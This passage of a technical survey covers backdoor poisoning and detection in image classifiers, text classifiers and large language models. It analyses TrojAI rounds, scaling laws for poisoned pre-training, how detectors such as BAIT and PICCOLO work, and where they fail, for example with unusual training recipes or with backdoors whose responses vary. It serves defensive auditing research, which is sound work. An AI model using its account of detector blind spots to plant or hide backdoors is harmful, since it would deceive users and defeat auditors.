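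That would fit the August 2023 question-answering round, where detectors did almost as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones, but not the language-model results, where they did much worse.

A more basic difficulty is that a classifier gives an output for each input but no estimate of how often that input occurs. If two models gave identical outputs on every possible text but one had trained on more poisoned data, their distances would differ, although no test of their outputs could tell them apart. Detectors can also inspect weights or search for a trigger, rather than only sampling random inputs.

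Tang and colleagues tested the theory with six detectors on four datasets and found that backdoors closer to the clean task were harder to detect. They also found that when there was little poisoned data, an attack was harder to implant if it kept the model's outputs on triggered inputs closer to those of a clean model. If this holds generally, making a backdoor harder to detect may also make it harder to plant.

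These tests covered only image classifiers. The theory predicts that more poison makes a backdoor easier to detect. The TrojAI text rounds showed no such pattern, but this is weak evidence against the theory because the other properties also varied in those rounds. A direct test should be easier with text than with images. Tang and colleagues had to train an image generator to estimate κ, whereas a language model can directly estimate how likely a sentence is with and without the trigger.

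### A solvable model of poisoned pre-training

Halder and colleagues study how much poisoned pre-training data raises a model's perplexity on clean text. They pre-trained language models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text. The poisoned documents contained a trigger followed by random characters or French. With ε as the poisoning rate, the damage roughly followed a power law:

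$$\frac{\text{perplexity of poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of clean model}}-1\ \approx\ C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponent a was surprisingly not a whole number. If the training objective changes smoothly with the amount of poison, ε, a small amount shifts the weights by about −εH⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian of the clean error and g is the gradient of the error on the poison. Clean error is flat at its minimum, so this shift raises it in proportion to ε², which would make a equal to 2.

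The same shift appears in the backdoor learning slope. A clean model does not minimize error on triggered inputs, so that error can fall in proportion to ε, while clean error rises only in proportion to ε². This helps explain why a model can learn a trigger from a small amount of poison with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

To obtain other exponents, Halder and colleagues built a simplified regression model with P features and D examples, in which each example carries information about one randomly chosen feature. Clean examples vary greatly in strength, and the probability that one is stronger than t is t^(−q). A poisoned example has a wrong label. A cap τ limits the influence of any single example. A low cap discards information from rare, strong clean examples, but a high cap lets poison do more damage. The best cap balances the two and depends on how much data there is for each feature:

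| | Scarce data (P/D fixed) | Ample data (P/D close to zero) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples per feature | A limited number | Very many |
| Effect of poison | Large errors on a few features | Small errors on every feature |
| Damage with cap τ | $K\tau^{-q}+C\varepsilon\tau^{2}$ | $(A\tau^{-(q-1)}+B\varepsilon\tau)^2$ |
| Best cap, in proportion to | $\varepsilon^{-1/(q+2)}$ | $\varepsilon^{-1/q}$ |
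| Damage with the best cap, in proportion to | $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$ | $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$ |
| Exponent if q = 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

K, C, A and B are constants within each regime. If q is 2, cutting the poisoning rate by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 10 when data is scarce and by a factor of 100 when it is ample. Low poisoning rates are therefore relatively more harmful when data is scarce. This pattern reverses if q is below about 1.24. The researchers' simulations of the simplified model matched both exponents.

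The theory does not predict the near-constant poison count that Souly and colleagues found. In both regimes, damage depends on the poisoning rate, so ten times as much data needs ten times as many poisoned examples for the same damage. But the theory measures damage to clean predictions, and its poison is applied to random features, whereas the poisoned examples in a backdoor attack share a trigger.

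If all the poisoned examples instead used one feature that no clean example used, the poison alone would determine the model's value for that feature, whatever the poisoning rate. But without regularisation, a single poisoned example would be enough, so even this version would not explain why the attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250.

The link to real language models is a conjecture. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time acts like the cap, because a briefly trained model has not yet learned along the directions in which its error changes slowly. This explanation requires many nearly flat directions, and they found signs of them in a model with 168 million parameters.

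But the fractional exponent they derive applies to runs that get longer as the poison gets rarer, while their experiments compare poisoning rates after the same amount of training. When the amount of training is fixed, their formula for the damage has three terms proportional to ε and one proportional to ε². If all four are positive, the fitted exponent must lie between 1 and 2, so the formula cannot produce the decline from 1 towards 0 that they describe in smaller models.

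### What more capacity should do

Adding features without adding data moves the solvable model towards the scarce-data regime. If q is above 1.24, this should lower the exponent, which makes low poisoning rates relatively more harmful. The exponent should stay the same if data grows in proportion to the features.

The text experiments do not follow this pattern. Between the models with 135 million and 774 million parameters, training data fell from about 64 to 21 tokens per parameter, yet the fitted exponent rose with model size. Halder and colleagues attribute the differences between sizes to a separate effect, a larger mismatch between training and evaluation in small models. The constant C also rose with model size. At low poisoning rates, a higher C means more damage and a higher exponent means less, so together they do not show that larger models are more fragile overall. The comparison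 may also be flawed, because the largest model's listed budget of 39.9 billion tokens is twice what the researchers' own formula gives.

Task distance doesn't clearly predict how model size affects backdoor detection, because it has no term for size. A larger model might match a clean one more closely on ordinary inputs, making its backdoor harder to detect, but it might also respond more reliably to the trigger, making detection easier.

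The clearest prediction, from Cinà and colleagues, is that more capacity makes a model more susceptible. They count weaker regularisation, more epochs or a larger network as more capacity. In their image experiments with 5% poison and ten epochs, the ASR was 42% for ResNet-18 and 72% for the larger ResNet-50. The moderate-fitting experiments on text are consistent with the prediction for epochs, but the evidence on size is mixed, even when models of different sizes train on the same data. None of these text experiments measured the learning slope.

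Someone could test the slope on text by freezing several pre-trained encoders, training a logistic regression head on each, and comparing each model's slope with its actual attack success rate at low poison counts. Cinà and colleagues trained the same kind of head on a frozen image network. This setup allows the slope to be calculated exactly.

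## How far the findings carry over to other models

An auditor will often have to check a model unlike any that researchers have tested. It may have a newer architecture or an unusual training recipe, or its backdoor may produce free text instead of a label. Much of what researchers know about detection depends on the particular models they used.

### From known models to unseen ones

Reese and colleagues distinguish two ways a detector can fail on new models. An overfitted detector has memorised the models its developers used to build it. An overspecialised detector works on models throughout its own round but not on other kinds of model.

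To measure overspecialisation, they took detectors from three TrojAI image-classification rounds and ran them on the models from the other two. These were the results for the teams they describe:

| Detectors from | Team | Own round | Earlier rounds | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Purdue–Rutgers | Good | – | Slight success in December 2020, poor in February 2021 |
| August 2020 | SRI | Good | – | Slight success in both |
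| December 2020 | UC San Diego | Good | Poor | Poor |
| December 2020 | SRI | Slightly worse than UC San Diego | Slightly better than UC San Diego | Slightly better than UC San Diego |
| December 2020 | Purdue–Rutgers | Good | Good for several detectors | None did well |
| February 2021 | SRI | Good | Poor | – |
| February 2021 | Purdue–Rutgers | Good | Good on August 2020, fair on December 2020 | – |

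The Purdue–Rutgers team's detectors improved only on earlier rounds, whose training models the team could already download. None of the detectors in the table did well on a later round, which is closer to an auditor's situation. Reese and colleagues still count the team's results as a success for the programme, because its detectors covered more rounds each time.

Overfitting was a smaller problem. In the February 2021 round, three early Purdue–Rutgers detectors did very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden test and holdout sets. The team's next detector did worse on the training models but better on both hidden sets. Across the teams examined, detectors did not do noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions had not made them overfit to the test set. This is reassuring only about new models from the same round.

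The object-detection rounds support the same conclusion. In August 2022, when the models had two architectures and one source of images, ten teams produced detectors good enough for NIST's sensitivity analysis. In February 2023, with more architectures and several image sources, only one team did.

Reese and colleagues also conclude that newer architectures are harder to check for backdoors, but results from two teams suggest that age alone does not explain the differences. Reese and colleagues cite the vision transformer, which applies the architecture behind most language models to images. In September 2022, one team's detectors were right on 95% of ResNet-50 models and 77% of vision transformers, but only 67% of models built on MobileNet v2, which is older than the vision transformer. A second team also found MobileNet v2 the hardest of the three.

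Text detectors can fail on new models too. PICCOLO, a trigger-inversion detector, had a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models, mostly from three TrojAI text rounds. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, it detected 81% of the backdoored sentiment models from the January 2022 round, but almost none of a new set of backdoored film-review classifiers, even though these were trained in the ordinary way and used RoBERTa, an encoder that also appeared in the January round.

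### Unusual training

The same work then tested whether training a backdoor less or more intensively than usual makes it harder to detect. It used three detectors, two datasets and three kinds of trigger, for 18 comparisons. Less intensive training made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18, and more intensive training also did so in 12. These counts may understate the effect, because the detector PICCOLO already scored close to zero on film reviews, which left almost no room for a fall in three of the comparisons.

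The largest drop was in a detector trained on summary statistics of the weights of 100 models, half of them backdoored and all trained with ordinary settings. On one dataset, the share of backdoored models it caught fell from 100% to zero when the models were intensively trained. Their weights looked very different from those of the models it had learned from, so this is another case of overspecialisation, this time to training settings rather than architecture. The researchers suggest adding unusually trained models to its training examples but did not test this.

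These results may help explain why training settings had small and inconsistent effects in the TrojAI text rounds. NIST chose the settings from typical ranges, and a setting that matters little within its usual range can matter a lot outside it. Good performance on a TrojAI round alone therefore gives an auditor little reason to trust a detector on a model trained with unusual settings.

The experiments used only one encoder. The results also cover only backdoored models, so they do not show whether unusual training makes detectors raise more false alarms on clean models.

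### From classifiers to large language models

A sentiment classifier has two possible outputs, so a detector can take each label in turn and search for a word that makes the model output that label. A language model can write anything, so the detector has to look for both an unknown trigger and an unknown response.

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives two reasons why detection methods built for image classifiers are hard to adapt to language models. The number of possible token sequences is very large, and a detector has to exclude words such as "magnificent" that naturally push a model towards calling a review positive.

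When detection methods that worked on text classifiers fail on language models, a bigger obstacle than the number of possible triggers is probably that defenders don't know what response the trigger produces. The number of triggers can't explain the failure, because BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens and Llama 2's has 32,000, which gives them similar numbers of possible three-token triggers. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) adds that the quantity a detector tries to optimise fluctuates so much in language models that the search often fails to settle on an answer.

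DBS, another trigger-inversion detector, outperformed four rival methods on TrojAI's text classifiers. When a team from Purdue and UMass later adapted DBS and four other search methods to large language models, the five methods had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61.

#### How BAIT works

The same team's detector, BAIT, avoids searching for the trigger. It relies on the fact that a model trained to give one fixed response also learns the order of the tokens in that response. Given the first token, the model tends to complete the rest even without the trigger.

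BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a response, after many different clean prompts. For a candidate response with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, it estimates the average probability of each token after the first:

$$\bar p_i=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}P(t_i\mid x_j,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here x_j is one of m clean prompts. Suppose the attacker's response is "Buy Brand X today". After "Buy", a clean model would continue differently depending on the prompt, so the average probability of "Brand" would be tiny. A backdoored model might give "Brand" a probability of 0.95 whatever the prompt, and then do the same for "X" and "today". BAIT flags a model if it finds a sequence whose tokens all remain this likely.

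BAIT ranked all the models correctly in TrojAI's April 2024 round. The test set had six clean and six backdoored models, all built on Llama 2 7B, according to *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025). Random guessing would produce a perfect ranking only once in 924 attempts on average, so BAIT clearly did better than chance. But a detector that caught only 61% of such backdoors in the long run would still catch all six about one time in 20.

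There are 16 properties to compare and only 12 test models, so an analyst could find a combination of properties that fits almost any pattern of mistakes. The round therefore shows that BAIT can work, but not which of the builder's choices help or hinder it.

In the team's wider published tests, BAIT achieved an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 language models with eight architectures and six types of attack, according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026). This is good evidence that BAIT works on other architectures when the attacker's response is fixed.

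#### Fixed responses and changes of meaning

In TrojAI's October 2024 round, the submitted detectors all had a ROC-AUC below 0.6. If half of the 136 test models were backdoored, guessing would score between about 0.4 and 0.6 in 95% of cases, so these results are no better than chance. The detectors' average cross-entropy was above 1.0, which is worse than giving every model a 50% chance of being backdoored, because they often assigned high probabilities to wrong answers.

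The backdoors in this round changed the meaning of the response, using the made-up advertisements described earlier, instead of producing a fixed response. The advertised product depended on the question, so BAIT had no single sequence to find.

Two results suggest that this change mattered. A second detector, which measured how strongly a model had memorised particular sequences, had also scored 1.0 in the April round. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT missed a backdoor with varied responses, and attributes this to BAIT's assumption that the response is fixed.

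Bhasin and colleagues had a similar problem with their method, which looks for long runs of tokens that the model is almost certain about. They also studied five models whose backdoors made them comply with harmful requests. These models' responses varied and were not unusually probable, so the researchers instead used a separate model to score how harmful each response was. An auditor could do the same only after guessing what kind of behaviour the attacker wanted.

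Still, the two rounds differed in more than the response. The April models continued text, while the October models followed instructions. The October set was also much larger, and it is unclear whether BAIT was among the detectors that failed on it. The change of response very likely explains why methods that look for fixed sequences would fail, but it may not explain the whole gap between 1.0 and less than 0.6.

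The linear probes described earlier found traces of the October backdoors in the models, but the detectors could not find these traces without the trigger. To measure the effect of the response, researchers could train the same base models with the same triggers, half with fixed responses and half with changes of meaning.

### From images to text

Two of the theories in the previous section have experimental support only from images, so it matters whether image results hold for text. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) report the largest image experiment in *SoK*. They fine-tuned four standard image networks on three datasets at four poisoning rates, repeating every combination five times. In total, they trained 11,120 backdoored models and 60 clean ones. In 10,800 of the backdoored models, the trigger was a simple patch that varied in size, position and colour.

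One study of four networks found that trigger size affected vulnerability to backdoors more than the poisoning rate did. Architecture also mattered, and AlexNet, the oldest of the four, was the most resistant.

The table compares the image results with the text results from earlier sections. The detectability results for images come from Reese and colleagues.

| Property | Outcome | Images | Text | Do they agree? |
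|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of trigger | Susceptibility | More important than poisoning rate | Longer triggers were easier to learn in code models | Yes, it matters in both |
| Amount of poison | Susceptibility | Affects success | Affects success, with the count usually more important than the rate | Yes, but these image studies do not separate count from rate |
| Batch size | Susceptibility | Affects success | Smaller batches gave a higher ASR in code models | Yes, it matters in both |
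| Architecture | Susceptibility | AlexNet was more resistant | No clear difference between four encoders at high poisoning rates | Unknown |
| Architecture | Detectability | Less than 2 points in three rounds, but larger for some teams in a fourth | Little effect in some rounds, almost 20 points in another | Partly |
| Batch size | Detectability | Larger batches were harder by 11 points in one round | At most 4 points, in different directions | No |
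| Number of epochs | Detectability | More epochs were harder in two rounds, easier in a third | More epochs were harder in one round; other results are weak or show no effect | Partly |

The findings are most consistent on susceptibility, although the evidence on batch size is thin. That evidence comes from Karra and colleagues' handwritten-digit classifiers and from the code experiments, which did not separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of updates.

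The text and image results on architecture are hard to compare because BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ALBERT are much more similar to each other than AlexNet and ResNet are. A fairer text experiment would compare LSTMs with encoder-only and decoder-only transformers at low poison counts.

Some of the image findings on detectability are too inconsistent to compare with other results. For the February 2021 round, Reese and colleagues first write that detection was harder when more of the training data contained the trigger, then conclude that it was harder when less of the data did. For August 2022, they conclude that larger triggers were easier to detect, but they report a detection accuracy of 78% for models with larger triggers and 89% for those with smaller ones.

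Results from image models do not always carry over even to other image models. Neural Cleanse, an early trigger-inversion detector, found anomalies in only about 18% of the models that Karra and colleagues trained.

Even two sets of small malware classifiers gave opposite results. Among models that checked PDF files, those with more layers were harder for the detectors to classify, and those using tanh, a function that limits each unit's output to between −1 and 1, were easier. Among models that checked Android apps, both patterns reversed. Each set had only 120 test models, and the differences were between five and nine points. If the detectors tended to fail on the same models, all of these differences could be due to chance.

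### Why coverage is thin

Many of these contradictions are hard to resolve because researchers have so few models for each combination of settings. Training all of the roughly 900 million models possible in the February 2021 image round, at 5 to 10 hours each, would take one A100 processor at least half a million years. Larger models would take even longer.

Researchers can use the same models to study several choices through a crossed design, which combines each option for one choice with each option for the others. For example, if half of 300 models use a large batch and half use a small one, and half of each group also use a high learning rate, all 300 contribute to the comparisons of both batch size and learning rate.

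The precision of an estimated effect depends less on the number of possible combinations of settings than on how many models share each setting and whether the settings vary independently. Researchers need more models to measure interactions, such as whether batch size matters more at a high learning rate. They have to compare two differences, each based on half of the models, so they need about four times as many models to measure an effect of the same size with the same precision.

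### How many models a comparison needs

Suppose a detector is right on 85% of models with one encoder and 75% of models with another. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false finding if the encoders are really the same. The number of models they need for each encoder is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.85\times0.15+0.75\times0.25\big]}{(0.85-0.75)^2}\approx247$$

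The 1.96 sets the 5% level and the 0.84 sets the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual results vary. The required number grows quickly as the difference shrinks:

| Accuracies to tell apart | Models per group |
|---|---|
| 94% and 74% | About 50 |
| 85% and 75% | About 250 |
| 85% and 80% | About 900 |

TrojAI's August 2023 question-answering round had 80 test models per encoder. That was enough to detect the gap of almost 20 points between its easiest and hardest encoders, but a gap of 10 points could easily have gone undetected.

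Running more detectors on the same models helps less than it seems to. If k detectors are all tested on each model and the correlation between their results is ρ, they provide as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent results. With ten detectors and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.8 results per model instead of ten.

Testing many properties further increases the number of models needed. If researchers test 16 unrelated properties at the 5% level and none has any effect, they have a 56% chance of at least one false finding. Dividing the 5% threshold by 16 corrects for this, but raises the number of models needed in the first example from about 250 to about 450 per group.

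Researchers could need fewer models if they trained them in pairs that share the same data, trigger and random seed but differ in encoder. A detector with 85% accuracy on one encoder and 75% on the other would be right on one model and wrong on the other in 32.5% of pairs if its results were independent. If matching reduced this to 20%, about 155 pairs would be enough to detect the difference in accuracy.

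### A study for auditors

An auditor would want a study that measures susceptibility and detectability on the same models. Such a study could combine four encoders, two amounts of training, two batch sizes, and either full fine-tuning or a LoRA adapter, which gives 32 recipes. With four poison counts and four random seeds per recipe, researchers would train 512 backdoored models, including 256 for each amount of training, 256 for each batch size and 256 for each training method.

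They would also train an unpoisoned model for each combination of recipe and seed, 128 in total. Each could serve as the reference for all four poison counts. If detectors raised false alarms on 10% of these models, the margin of error on that rate would be about five percentage points.

Training all 640 models would take 3,200 to 6,400 hours if each took as long as TrojAI's simple image classifiers. Eight A100 processors could train them in roughly 17 to 33 days, not counting time spent tuning the learning rate for each encoder. The same study with large language models would take far more computing time.

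The researchers should keep and publish every failed backdoor. When they compare detectors, they should report results separately for strong, weak and failed backdoors. If a third of the backdoors in each group failed, about 170 working ones would remain for each batch size, enough to detect a difference of about 12 points but not 10.

The researchers could test whether a detector carries over by developing it on three encoders and testing it on the fourth, repeating this until each encoder has been held out once. They should set any alarm threshold before looking at the held-out encoder's results. They could also hold out unusual training recipes and, in a study of language models, backdoors that change the meaning of a response.

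Four encoders would be a small sample of architectures, however many models the researchers trained on each. If they mainly wanted to know how a detector performs on unseen architectures, they would learn more from 16 encoders with 32 backdoored models each than from four with 128 each. Both designs take 512 training runs.
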